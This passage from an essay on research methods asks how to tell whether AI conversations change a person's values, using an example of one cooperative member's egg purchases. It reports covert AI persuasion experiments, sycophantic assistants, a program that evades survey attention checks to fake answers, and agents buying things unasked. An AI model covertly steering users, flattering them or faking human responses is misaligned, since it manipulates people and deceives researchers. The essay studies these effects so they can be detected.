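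These correlations compare different people, but the cooperative's board is asking about a change in one person. A 2006 review by Thomas Webb and Sheeran is more relevant because it covers 47 experiments that succeeded in changing people's intentions. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 SD and behavior by 0.36 SD, though some of that behavior was self-reported. An effect on actions about half as large as the effect on stated intentions would therefore not be unusual in an AI study.

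### Asking about the same thing

Some of the low correlations arose because researchers asked about one thing and observed another. In *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, Ajzen and Fishbein (1977) describe attitudes and acts by their target, action, context and time. They found strong relationships only when at least the target and the action matched. LaPiere asked in his letter about Chinese guests in general, but the owners had met two particular people who arrived with LaPiere himself, a white American professor.

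Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard showed in 1979 that questions about attitudes predict behavior better when they describe that behavior more specifically. They asked women about their attitudes to birth control and found out two years later whether they had used the pill. Use of the pill correlated at 0.08 with attitudes to birth control in general, 0.32 with attitudes to the pill, 0.53 with attitudes to using it, and 0.57 with attitudes to using it during the next two years.

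Answers to a broad question can also match behavior if the researcher adds up many acts. In 1976 Russell Weigel and Lee Newman measured people's concern for the environment and then gave them 14 chances to act on it, such as signing petitions, picking up litter and recycling. Concern correlated at 0.62 with the total, and less with any single act. Values are broad, so a researcher who asks Ruth how much she cares about animals should compare her answer with a total over months of purchases. If the researcher compares it with a single signature, the two could disagree without either being wrong.

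Questions matched closely to a behavior tend to predict it best but to be the least informative about what a person values. "Will you buy free-range eggs at this shop this month?" should predict Ruth's purchases well, because her answer depends on her habits, her budget, the shop's prices and her beliefs about the farm. Her answer could therefore change because any of these changed, even if her values did not.

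### One disposition at different costs

In 1963, the psychologist Donald Campbell gave another explanation of LaPiere's result. Refusing guests by letter is easy, while refusing a polite couple standing at the desk is awkward and loses a sale. An owner with a moderate dislike of Chinese guests might therefore refuse them by letter but not in person. Campbell thought owners would have been inconsistent only if they had accepted Chinese guests by letter and then turned them away in person.

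Kaiser, Byrka and Hartig revived this idea in 2010 as the Campbell paradigm. On this view, answers and acts express a single disposition, and each has its own difficulty, which includes money, time, effort and the risk of disapproval. Campbell had proposed a strict rule, under which anyone who does something hard also does everything easier. Kaiser and Wilson (2019), in *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model*, explain why the newer version works with probabilities instead: the strict rule leaves no room for error. Kaiser, Arnold and Otto (2014), in *Attitudes and Defaults Save Lives and Protect the Environment Jointly and Compensatorily*, give the formula:

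ln(p / (1 − p)) = disposition − difficulty

Here p is the probability that a person performs the act, and the left side is called the log-odds. If the disposition equals the difficulty, the log-odds are 0 and the probability is 50 percent.

Organ donation shows how much difficulty can matter. About 10 percent of people are donors in countries where they have to sign up, compared with about 90 percent in countries where they are donors unless they opt out. Kaiser and colleagues estimate that about 30 percent would agree if everyone had to send back a card with a decision. If the average disposition is 0 in all three cases, the difficulties are about 2.2 for signing up, −2.2 for staying in and 0.8 for agreeing by card. A change in paperwork can therefore change the donor status of 80 people in every hundred without changing how any of them feel about donation.

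Suppose that conversations with an AI raise people's disposition to protect hens from 0 to 0.5. The table shows what would happen to an answer and two acts if everyone started at the same point. The acts and their difficulties are invented.

| | Difficulty | Before | After | People needed per group | Chance of detection with 500 per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing in a survey that hens need an outdoor run | 0 | 50% | 62% | 250 | 98% |
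| Donating one's own money to a hen charity | 3 | 4.7% | 7.6% | 1,100 | 47% |
| Giving up eggs | 5 | 0.7% | 1.1% | 7,500 | 11% |

The sample sizes give an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 percent significance level. The odds rise by the same factor, about 1.65, in every row. Yet a researcher with 500 people in each group would almost certainly find an effect on the survey answer and probably miss the one on giving up eggs. The researcher might well publish the conclusion that the AI changed what people said but not what they did.

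By the same calculation, a few hundred people per group may be enough if the researcher chooses to measure an act that about half of people already perform, such as picking the free-range box when it costs only slightly more.

### Objections to the model

The oldest objection is that the model is circular, because researchers infer a disposition from what people do and then use it to explain what they do. Campbell worried about this himself. Kaiser and Wilson answer that researchers can measure the disposition with one set of responses and use it to predict a different set. They tested this with data from the 1984 US presidential election, when 2,257 people gave 44 reactions to Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale. A single scale built from these reactions raised the chance of correctly identifying a Reagan or Mondale voter from 58 to 87 percent.

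The prediction is impressive, but the votes were self-reported, and it is easy for people to vote for a candidate they like. Two separate attitudes also fit the data better than one. Liking Reagan and liking Mondale correlated at only −0.44, so some people liked both candidates and others liked neither. Concern for hens and concern for prices could likewise change separately, and a single scale from one to the other would hide that.

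A second objection is that attitudes may matter less when they are hard to act on. In the model, disposition and difficulty are separate terms, so the same difference in disposition should change the log-odds equally for easy and hard acts. Kaiser and Schultz (2009), in *The Attitude-Behavior Relationship*, compared this with three rival accounts, in which the link between attitudes and behavior strengthens with difficulty, weakens with it, or is weakest at both extremes. In their pooled sample of 3,338 people, environmental attitudes correlated with behavior at 0.54, and the link did not vary with difficulty once they excluded acts that almost everyone or almost no one performed.

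Wyss, Knoch and Berger (2022) found otherwise when they used real money in *When and how pro-environmental attitudes turn into behavior*. Their 1,536 participants made 25 choices between a bonus that came with carbon emissions and an option with neither. For most participants, the bonus ranged from 20 cents to $1. To make the emissions real, the researchers drew a choice at random and, depending on what the participant had chosen, bought and retired European emission certificates. Environmental attitudes predicted choices better when the bonus was small, when the emissions were large and when people had more self-control.

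*Experimental evidence of an environmental attitude-behavior gap in high-cost situations* (Farjam, Nikolaychuk and Bravo, 2019) reports a similar gap. According to a summary by Linnaeus University, Americans generally put money into preventing emissions when the stakes were low but not when they were high. The Campbell paradigm also predicts less investment at higher stakes. A weaker link between attitudes and investment can fit the model too, if researchers measure the link in percentage points. In the hen example, a half-unit difference in disposition makes a difference of 12 percentage points on the survey item and 3 on the donation. A weaker link would count against the model only if it were also weaker in log-odds.

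Much of the evidence for the model consists of people's answers to questions about their behavior. *Environmental Attitudes in 28 European Countries Derived From Atheoretically Compiled Opinions* notes that the usual scales in this tradition consist of self-reported past behavior. When people's opinions and their reported behavior form one neat scale, this may be because both came from the same questionnaire. The experiments with real money therefore deserve more weight on the question of cost.

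The model also assumes that each act is about equally hard for everyone, or at least that the order of difficulty is the same. Kaiser and colleagues report that in environmental research the model fits about 95 percent of people in a given society. Difficulty can still differ greatly between places. In their example, 2 percent of drivers in Eindhoven turned off their engines at red lights, compared with 41 percent in Zürich, where there were reminder signs and a yellow light came on before the green. Within the cooperative, 60 cents is a bigger obstacle for a member who has just lost a job.

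Finally, the disposition in the formula is closer to an attitude than to a value, so new facts can raise it even if the person's values stay the same. The model can explain why someone's answer changed when their behavior didn't, but we can't use it to distinguish a changed value from a changed belief.

### The case for trusting answers

People often assume that actions are the better evidence. Psychologists who study measurement have found a problem with this: many behavioral measures give different results when the same person repeats them. Dang, King and Inzlicht, in *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?* (2020), define reliability as a share of variance:

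reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance)

Unreliable measures make a relationship look weaker than it is, an effect called attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If the true correlation between concern for animals and behavior is 0.8, and a researcher measures concern with a reliability of 0.8 and behavior with a reliability of 0.3, the observed correlation is 0.8 × √0.24, or about 0.39. A reader would think the two were only loosely related when they are closely related.

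Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) compared self-reports with behavior in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*. They gave 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin 39 measures of willingness to take risks, including questionnaires and tasks such as inflating a virtual balloon that might burst. Six months later, 109 of them repeated all the measures. Their questionnaire scores correlated with their earlier scores at 0.68 on average, and their task scores at only 0.46. The tasks barely correlated with the questionnaires (0.06) or with each other (0.08).

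Unreliable measurement cannot explain a correlation as low as 0.06. With reliabilities of 0.68 and 0.46, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as about 0.45. Dividing 0.06 by √(0.68 × 0.46) gives a corrected correlation of about 0.11, and Frey and colleagues also found that the gap persisted after correction. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the pattern with 358 measures and 579,114 people. Reliability averaged 0.61 for questions about willingness to take risks and 0.25 for behavioral tasks, but differences in reliability explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how well measures agreed. The tasks and the questions seem mostly to measure different things.

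Dang and colleagues suggest that answers and actions can disagree because a laboratory task shows how people respond to an unusual situation, often when trying as hard as they can, while on a questionnaire they report how they usually behave. People who score high on narcissism or psychopathy do about as well as others on tests of empathy but describe themselves as less empathetic. They may be able to empathize but seldom want to. What people usually want is more relevant to their values than what they can do.

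A task can also be unreliable because everyone responds to it in the same way. Almost everybody is slower to name the ink color when the word "green" is printed in red. Researchers can therefore use the task to study what slows people down, but they can learn little from it about how people differ. Many laboratory tasks come from this kind of research.

The board and an experimenter need different things from a measure. An experimenter compares averages, so random error in an outcome only makes an effect harder to detect. A true effect of 0.3 SD appears as 0.27 SD on a measure with reliability 0.8 and as 0.16 SD on one with reliability 0.3. Detecting it with 80 percent probability takes about 220 people per group on the first measure and about 580 on the second. Researchers can therefore compensate for low reliability by recruiting more people.

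The board has only one Ruth. If nothing about a person has changed, 95 percent of the differences between two scores fall within this range:

±1.96 × √(2 × (1 − reliability)) SD

Ruth's score would have to move by more than 1.2 SD before the board could rule out ordinary variation if the measure's reliability were 0.8, and by more than 2.3 SD if it were 0.3. A change of 2.3 SD is about the distance between an average member and one more committed than 99% of members. A single shopping trip is therefore very weak evidence about her, although months of receipts may be good evidence.

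Corneille and Gawronski (2024) make a related case in *Self-reports are better measurement instruments than implicit measures*. Researchers use implicit measures to infer thoughts and feelings from evidence such as reaction times and errors, without asking about them. Corneille and Gawronski argue that researchers adopted these measures partly because of mistaken beliefs about the weaknesses of self-reports. They clarify in *Reply to 'Temporal stability in measurements matters only for stable constructs'* (2025) that their conclusion does not extend to every behavioral measure. They also agree with their critic that stability over time is a virtue in a measure of lasting traits but not of passing states. A study that looks for a lasting change in values needs a measure of lasting traits.

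### The case for trusting actions

Economists object to self-reports because "talk is cheap", as Frey and colleagues put it. An answer has no consequences for the person giving it, so even a slight wish to please someone can change what they say.

Suppose 1,000 shoppers would each pay some amount extra for free-range eggs, with their limits spread evenly between nothing and $2. Each would also give up five cents to please a researcher who obviously likes hens. In a survey, that wish to please can be enough to make any of them say that hens matter a great deal. In a shop where the free-range box costs 60 cents more, it changes the choice of only the 25 people whose limit is between 55 and 60 cents.

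The price also filters out small, sincere changes in values. If an AI makes all 1,000 people care slightly more about hens, by an amount worth five cents, only 25 of them switch boxes. The price does not filter out large influences. De Quidt and colleagues could still shift choices about real money by asking for a favor.

Actions can also hide what people think. The owners served the Chinese couple with real money involved, but anyone who concluded from this that they had no prejudice would have been badly wrong. An act is stronger evidence of an attitude when it is harder than the alternative. Serving a guest was easy and compatible with almost any attitude, but refusing one in person would have been strong evidence of prejudice because it was awkward and meant losing money.

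### What the two sides dispute

Both sides accept that people sometimes misreport and that single acts are noisy evidence. They disagree about why answers are so consistent. Defenders of self-report think people draw on many remembered episodes, so their answers resemble an average over many acts. Critics can reply that a flattering self-image may produce equally consistent answers. High reliability doesn't show which side is right, because a measure can be consistently wrong, like a bathroom scale that always adds two kilos.

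Reports from people who know the participants are better evidence. Frey and colleagues cite a review of impulsivity research in which these reports correlated at about 0.5 with self-reports but only about 0.1 with behavioral tasks. This counts against the idea that people mostly flatter themselves in self-reports, although friends may partly repeat what a person says about themselves. General questions also have limits. *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency* reports that people's overall taste for risk does not predict well how often they take particular risks.

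Records from ordinary life would be more decisive. Bagaïni and colleagues call for studies that use measures of risk-taking to predict hospital visits, investments or arrests, and say such work is scarce. An equivalent study of values would test whether a questionnaire or a laboratory task better predicts a year of food purchases. Most evidence against behavioral measures comes from laboratory tasks like the virtual balloon, so it should not be extended to purchase records.

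Even that would not show whether the measure that best predicts differences between people is also the best at detecting a change that an AI caused. Ruth's answers might predict her shopping very well in ordinary months and still be easy for a persuasive assistant to shift for an afternoon. Researchers would need many experiments that measured both answers and recorded acts, as Webb and Sheeran had for intentions. They could then check whether the conversations that changed answers most also changed later purchases most.

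### The four possible patterns

An experiment that measures both answers and actions has four possible outcomes. Each is consistent with a change in values under some conditions, but each also has other possible explanations that a further test could tell apart.

| What moved | Rival explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Both | New beliefs, compliance with the AI, or a wish to please that affected both measures | A recorded act that involves the same value but different facts |
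| Only answers | Demand effects, expressive answers, or a real change that the act was too costly to show | A private and cheaper act that about half of people perform |
| Only actions | The AI asked for the act or made it easier, or the survey had no room to register a change | A second act that the AI did nothing to encourage, and questions about hard trade-offs |
| Neither | No change, a change too small to detect, the wrong measures, or opposite changes that cancel out | A larger sample, a check that the measures can register a difference, and a comparison of how spread out the answers are |

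When a person's answers and actions change in the same direction, some errors become less likely, such as mistaking a new reading of one survey question for a change in values. But a new belief about how hens live can change both Ruth's ranking and her purchases, even if her values stay the same. So the board would still have to look at a case that this belief doesn't affect, such as whether she has also stopped avoiding soap tested on animals.

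When people's answers change but their actions don't appear to, the researcher should first calculate how large a change in action to expect. In the hen example, a rise in agreement from 50 to 62 percent goes with a rise of 2.8 percentage points in donations. A study with 500 people per group might find that donations rose from 4.7 to 5.7 percent, with a 95 percent interval for the change from −1.8 to 3.8 points. That interval includes both zero and 2.8, so the answers and the donations don't disagree. With 5,000 people per group and the same donation rates, the interval would run from about 0.1 to 1.9. Donations would then have risen less than expected from the change in answers, and demand effects or expressive responding would be more plausible.

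The expected figure depends on the Campbell paradigm being roughly right, and Wyss and colleagues' results suggest the figure may be too high for demanding acts. Testing an easier act avoids most of that problem. If people who talked with the AI say they care more about hens but don't choose the free-range box even when it costs the same and nobody is watching, the difficulty of acting can't be the explanation. Habit could still explain their choice, so the test should use a product they don't already buy every week.

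When an AI affects people's actions but not their answers, it has usually changed something about the act. In the formula, lowering an act's difficulty by 0.5 has the same effect on that act as raising the disposition by 0.5. If the AI fills in the form for the hen charity, donations may rise from 4.7 to 7.6 percent while agreement in the survey stays at 50 percent. A change in disposition would have raised both. The extra signatures in the petition experiments came mainly from existing supporters, so they look more like the result of a change in the act. Ruth's assistant could likewise affect which eggs she buys, without changing her disposition, by moving the cheapest ones to the top of her list.

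Someone who already gives animal welfare the highest rating cannot give it a higher one, so a real increase in concern could change what that person does without changing the rating. Questions about trade-offs, such as how much extra someone would pay for free-range eggs, leave more room for answers to rise.

If neither self-reports nor behavior change, the width of the confidence intervals matters more than the absence of a significant effect. The researcher should decide how large a change would be worrying and check whether the study can exclude it. It also helps to give the same measures to people whose values surely differ, such as volunteers at an animal shelter and members of a bargain-hunting club. If the two groups score alike, the measures are too insensitive to detect much change in anyone.

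An average can also stay the same while people's values diverge. If an AI raises the disposition of half the participants by 0.5 and lowers that of the other half by the same amount, agreement with the survey item goes to 62 percent in one half and 38 percent in the other, and the overall figure remains 50 percent. Donations would rise only from 4.7 to 5.3 percent, which most studies would miss. An AI that tells people what they already want to hear could easily have this effect. To detect it, researchers would have to measure values before the conversations and then, in both the AI group and the comparison group, compare the changes in people who initially cared a lot with the changes in everyone else.

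## Measuring over weeks of ordinary AI use

Ruth's ranking changed over seven months, but most of the experiments described so far measured people minutes after one conversation. A preference that lasts only a day is hardly a value, so if Ruth puts prices first on the evening after a long talk about the budget and animals first again on Thursday, her values have probably not changed. Researchers can't distinguish a changed value from a passing shift unless they measure people again later.

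### How much of an effect remains

In the 2025 experiments on political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after their conversations with GPT-4o. For conversations about ten issues taken from opinion polls, 36 percent of the immediate effect remained, compared with 42 percent for conversations about a much wider set of issues.

The longest follow-up comes from the 2026 comparison of AI with expert human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues collected new ratings from 2,782 people five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had dropped, as already described, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 points, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

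| Conversations | Time until follow-up | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on UK policy issues | 1 month | 36 to 42% |
| AI on US presidential candidates (Lin and colleagues) | 41 days | 34% |
| AI on UK policy issues | 5 to 10 months, median 10 | 14% |
| Human persuaders on the same issues | 5 to 10 months, median 10 | 5% |

These figures do not fit a steady rate of loss. If 40 percent of an effect survived each month, about 0.01 percent would be left after ten months. The studies used different models and issues, but a gap that large suggests much of the effect fades within weeks and the rest fades slowly. The averages also don't show whether everyone kept a little or a few people kept a lot. The board would be more worried if a few people kept a lot.

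An effect can also shrink because the comparison group's views change. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) describes an experiment in which some people talked with an AI about a misconception they held and others had a neutral AI conversation. Over the next two months, the difference between the groups narrowed by 15.8 points. Belief in the misconception rose by 6.0 points among people whose misconception the AI had addressed, but fell by 9.8 points in the neutral group. The decline in the neutral group accounted for about 62 percent of the narrowing. A researcher who reported only the difference would have concluded that the correction wore off much faster than it did.

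Ordinary use also involves many conversations. Suppose a person has one conversation a month, each moves them by 10 points, and 40 percent of the accumulated effect remains by the next. The total after each conversation approaches 10 / (1 − 0.4), or about 16.7 points, and falls to about 6.7 just before the next. This assumes that later conversations persuade as well as the first, which is doubtful if they repeat the same facts. But it shows why the fading of a single conversation's effect is limited reassurance about someone who talks with an assistant most days.

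### People who drop out

Long studies lose participants, and this biases the result if different sorts of people leave each group. Suppose an assistant keeps arguing against farm regulation, and the participants who care most about animals get tired of it and quit. Nobody in the comparison group has that reason to leave. The people who remain in the AI group will then care less about animals, on average, than those in the comparison group, even if the assistant has changed no one's values.

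Dropout varies widely between studies. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports that 82 percent of participants returned for a disguised follow-up at least four weeks after talking with a chatbot that posed as a partisan. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with voice conversations about feminism, roughly 29 percent dropped out. A test for uneven dropout narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.064), so the dropout may still have been uneven.

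Small studies can hardly test whether people who drop out differ from those who stay. Teng and colleagues compared the six people who skipped their two-week follow-up with the 47 who returned, and found no significant differences in age, gender or first ratings. With only six people in one group, a difference would have to be very large to be significant.

For *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), researchers assigned 1,400 Americans to one of three kinds of AI or to no AI. In the AI groups, 15.7 percent did not complete all 12 sessions, while 10 percent of the group without AI did not complete its two surveys. The study reports no significant difference in dropout between conditions (χ² = 2.05, p = 0.36). Those two numbers fit a test of three groups, so the test probably compared the AI groups only with each other. If the four groups were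 equal in size, a gap this large between the AI groups and the group without AI would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time.

The control group can lose more people than the AI group. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), which lasted three weeks, 28 of 183 participants left, 57 percent of them from the control group. The researchers had planned in advance to analyze only people who finished. This prevented them from choosing the most convenient analysis later, but it did not remove the bias from excluding people who left.

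A researcher can calculate how much damage dropout could have done. The most cautious method assumes the worst about every missing answer. On a 0–100 scale:

width of the possible range = 100 × (share missing with AI + share missing without AI)

With 15.7 percent of the AI group and 10 percent of the group without AI missing, the range is 25.7 points wide. If the remaining participants average 60 with AI and 50 without, the true effect could be anywhere from −4.4 to 21.3 points. This method needs no assumptions about who left, but it is rarely informative unless almost everyone stays.

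In 2009 the economist David Lee proposed a calculation that gives a narrower range. It assumes that being assigned to the AI group can make people leave but never makes anyone stay who would otherwise have left. Some people who answered in the comparison group would then have dropped out if given the AI. Here they make up (90 − 84.3) / 90, or 6.3 percent, of that group's respondents. The researcher removes the highest 6.3 percent of the comparison group's answers and recalculates the effect, then does the same with the lowest 6.3 percent. If answers follow a bell curve, this moves the comparison average by 0.13 SD in either direction, so an observed effect of 0.20 SD becomes a range of 0.07 to 0.33 SD.

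Researchers can also check how their results change under particular assumptions about the missing people. In the misconception experiment, the neutral group accounted for 62 percent of the narrowing. That figure falls to 49 percent if the group's missing members held beliefs 20 points higher than the researchers had estimated, and to 39 percent if they were 30 points higher. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 1.7 and 3.5 percent of people during the sessions, somewhat unevenly. They filled in each missing answer with the person's initial attitude, which assumes the conversation had no effect, and their main results held.

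### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

A field experiment from November 2026 comes much closer to Ruth's situation than a single paid conversation does. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 participants to one of three conditions:

- a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against the participant's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally
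- an unmodified chatbot
- an unmodified chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation

Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (SD), equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 SD, equivalent to 21 points. Both results come from self-reports, so they do not show whether anyone voted, donated or bought anything differently.

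The covert effect was small, and chance probably doesn't explain why. If the three groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison would give a 95 percent interval of roughly −0.05 to 0.12 SD for that effect. Uneven dropout would not eliminate the difference between the covert and open effects. If dropout rates differed as much as they did between the AI and no-AI groups in the sycophancy study, Lee's method would put the covert effect between −0.10 and 0.17 SD and the open effect between 0.23 and 0.49 SD.

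Kalla's own interpretation concerns exposure. Chatbots cannot force people into openly persuasive conversations, so survey experiments, which assign people to them, probably overstate the risk to democracies. An earlier paper with Kalla as a co-author, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), separates receiving a message from accepting it. Leaving aside differences between people, the overall effect is then:

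overall effect = share who receive the argument × average effect on those who receive it

If a covert argument worked as well as the open conversation, the result would imply that only about 9 percent of participants received one (0.034 / 0.36). This is believable because most people seldom ask a chatbot about economic policy. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also considers getting people's attention harder than persuading them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasion seen in studies has not appeared in the world. This apparent absence is weaker evidence than Kalla's experiment, because nobody would notice a one-point shift in public opinion without a comparison group.

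The covert arguments may also have been weaker. Much of a chatbot's persuasive effect seems to come from the facts it gives, and a point slipped into an answer about something else might contain only one or two claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its effect fell by 4.2 points.

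Chat logs could help researchers tell whether the average effect is small because of low exposure or weak arguments. The covert chatbot behaves like the unmodified one until the policy comes up, so the people whose chats reach that topic should be similar in both groups. Researchers could compare only those people. A large effect among them would suggest that low exposure is the main reason for the small average, while a small effect would suggest that the arguments are weak.

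Demand effects could also have inflated the result of the open conversation. Subtracting 0.26 SD, the worst case for weak hints about what the researchers expect, would leave 0.10 SD, still about three times the covert effect. But an openly persuasive conversation is a stronger hint, so the demand effect could be larger than 0.26 SD.

An experiment on disclosure gives some evidence against this explanation. In late July 2026, 1,500 people in the UK talked with a chatbot that argued for a position. The chatbot worked the same way for everyone, but some participants also read that it intended to persuade them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports that this disclosure reduced persuasion. If people mainly wanted to give the answer they thought the researchers wanted, learning the chatbot's aim should have moved them further toward its position. However, some may have taken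 the disclosure as a hint that the researchers hoped they would resist.

Timing probably matters as well. The open conversation came at the end of the experiment, so its effect may not yet have faded when participants answered. If it later faded like the effects in other studies, it would fall from 0.36 SD to about 0.13 to 0.15 SD after a month and to 0.05 SD after ten months. The difference between one open conversation and weeks of covert influence could therefore be much smaller in the long run than on the last day.

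Low exposure seems the most likely main reason for the gap, with weaker arguments and timing adding to it. But this offers the cooperative's board little reassurance, because Ruth talks with her assistant about suppliers and budgets most days, and animal welfare and prices come up constantly. Kalla's experiment shows the effect of adding covert arguments to ordinary use. It cannot show how ordinary use itself affects people's priorities, because the comparison group also used a chatbot for eight weeks.

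### When a question changes its meaning

Over weeks of use, an AI may change how someone interprets a survey question. Psychologists call this response shift. George Howard and colleagues described it in 1979, after people attended a workshop meant to make them less dogmatic and then rated themselves as more dogmatic than before. The workshop had taught them what dogmatism looked like, so they now recognized it in themselves.

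Health researchers, who ask patients to rate their quality of life over years of illness, distinguish three forms of change, which Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz named in 1999. A person's standards can change (recalibration), as when someone becomes stricter about what to rate a 7. The meaning of a term can change (reconceptualization), as when Ruth comes to think that "animal welfare" includes transport and slaughter. Or the person's priorities can change (reprioritization). The board is looking for reprioritization and has to rule out the other two.

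Anchoring vignettes can detect changed standards. These are short descriptions of imaginary people whom participants rate on the same scale as themselves. Gary King and colleagues demonstrated them in 2004 with a question about how much say people have in government. Chinese respondents rated their own say higher than Mexican respondents did, although Mexico had recently voted out its ruling party. When the researchers adjusted for how each group rated the same vignettes, the order reversed.

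Suppose Ruth rates how much each of these people cares about farm animals, from 0 to 10, and then rates herself:

| | Before | Later, if her standards rose | Later, if she cares less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana buys free-range eggs when they cost no more | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Ben pays a dollar extra for them | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Carla has given up eggs because of how hens live | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Ruth | 7 | 5 | 5 |

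Ruth's own rating falls from 7 to 5 in both later columns. She still places herself between Ben and Carla if her standards rose, but below Ben if she cares less.

This works only if she judges herself and the vignettes by the same standards, and if the conversations haven't changed how she understands the vignettes. If an assistant told her that free-range hens live no better than others, Ben's extra dollar would look less caring to her even if her standards hadn't changed. In an experiment, researchers can compare the AI group's vignette ratings with the comparison group's. If Ana, Ben and Carla each get similar ratings from both groups, a general change in standards is unlikely to explain a difference in how the groups rate themselves.

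Tests of measurement invariance look for a change in how several questions relate to the value behind them. They usually start from this model:

answer to a question = starting level + loading × underlying concern + error

A question's loading is how strongly it reflects people's concern for animals. Suppose three questions have loadings of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. If the AI group's concern falls by 0.5, its answers should fall by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. If answers fall only on the question containing the words "animal welfare", the AI has probably changed how people read those words.

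Researchers check in stages whether the questions measure the same thing across groups and occasions. They first test whether the same questions still belong together, then whether their loadings are equal, and then whether their starting levels are equal. If all three hold, researchers can compare the groups' average concern. If one question's starting level differs, they can allow for that difference and use the other questions to compare the groups.

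Invariance tests can fail to distinguish people who care less from people who have become stricter about the whole scale, because both changes can lower all the answers in the same proportions, and the model then fits equally well. Vignettes can reveal whether people have become stricter. The tests also need hundreds of participants, so they can show whether a questionnaire is safe to use in a study but not whether Ruth now reads it differently.

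### Answers written with AI, or by it

An AI can also influence the words people use to report their views. In an experiment published in 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant, built on the language model GPT-3, whose suggestions favored one side. Their posts leaned toward that side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards. Teng and colleagues cite newer work in which biased writing assistants shifted attitudes on social issues even when the researchers had warned people about the bias.

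When Ruth writes the board a note about her priorities and accepts her assistant's suggested sentences, the note is poor evidence of what she thought beforehand. Writing it may also change what she thinks. To distinguish a change in wording from a change in priorities, researchers can randomly assign people to write with or without suggestions, then ask everyone to rate their priorities some days later without help. If the notes differed between the groups but the later ratings didn't, that would mean the assistant changed only the wording.

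A language model can also complete the whole survey. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built a program that took online surveys on its own, with an invented identity and a memory of its earlier answers. It passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 attention checks, the questions researchers use to catch bots and careless participants. It could also infer a study's hypothesis and give answers that supported it, producing a demand effect even though no person took the survey.

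Such answers can create an effect where none exists. If a share *a* of the answers in each group comes from AI, then:

measured effect = (1 − a) × effect on people + a × difference between the AI-written answers

Suppose the conversations have no effect on people, but a tenth of the "participants" in each group are programs. The programs that talked with the persuasive chatbot give the agreement that seems expected, and score 1 SD higher than the programs in the comparison group. The study will report an effect of 0.10 SD. If the programs instead answer alike in both groups, they make a real effect look smaller.

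Attention checks no longer solve this problem, so researchers need other ways to confirm that a person is answering. They can verify identities when they recruit, interview a random subset of participants in person or by video, and check whether that subset shows the same effect as the rest. The board has an easier task because it can have Ruth answer on paper at a meeting.

### Purchases made by an agent

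Advice from an AI can change what people buy without changing what they value. *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans in July 2026 and randomly assigned them to learn the past inflation rate, talk with an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes, do both, or do neither. The AI generally recommended cutting back. Its advice changed how people's expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but their understanding of economic concepts stayed largely the same. If Ruth's grocery bill falls after she talks with an AI about inflation, she may be following its suggestion rather than acting on changed values.

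In December 2026, Fortune reported that OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, could browse the web, send email and make purchases through users' connected accounts without being asked. An agent's purchases may therefore be weak evidence of the user's values. Its gifts to charity may be weak evidence too, if the user tells it to give $20 a month to good causes and lets it choose them.

The board would therefore need a log that separates Ruth's instructions from what the agent did with them:

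| What the log records | What the purchase shows about Ruth |
|---|---|
| Ruth asks for free-range eggs by name | Her choice, unless the agent suggested the wording |
| Ruth asks for "the usual, under $90" and the agent picks the eggs | Her budget, but little about hens |
| The agent proposes a basket and Ruth approves it | That she did not object, if she looked |
| Ruth replaces the agent's eggs with another box | Strong evidence, because she took the trouble |

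Suppose 40 of the last 50 boxes of eggs Ruth bought before she had the agent were free-range, or 80 percent. Of the 40 boxes the agent has ordered since, only 12 were, or 30 percent. Most of this drop came from the agent's choices, so it is weak evidence of a large change in Ruth's priorities. According to the log, she mentioned eggs in only five of her instructions and asked for free-range in four of them. The agent chose the other 35 boxes, and eight of those were free-range.

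The log should also record which options the agent considered and when its developer updated the model. If all five board members' purchases shift in the same week as an update, the update is a more likely cause than a change in each member's values. Researchers can also give Ruth's instructions to a new agent with no memory of her. If it buys the same cheap eggs, the original agent's choice probably reflects its defaults or the shop's prices rather than anything it has learned about her.

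Ruth's instructions to the agent are still imperfect evidence, because months of conversation may have influenced them. She could therefore do some of her shopping without the agent, on randomly chosen days so that she doesn't keep the easy trips for herself. If she chooses free-range eggs on 9 of 12 such trips, the 95 percent interval for her own rate is about 43 to 95 percent. That excludes the agent's rate of 30 percent, but her rate could still have fallen moderately from 80 percent.

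An agent that both shops for Ruth and fills in her surveys would create a more serious problem. It could use the same stored profile for both tasks, so her answers and purchases would agree even if the profile were wrong. Their agreement would be weak evidence of her values until she had answered or shopped by herself.

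## A worked study from design to verdict

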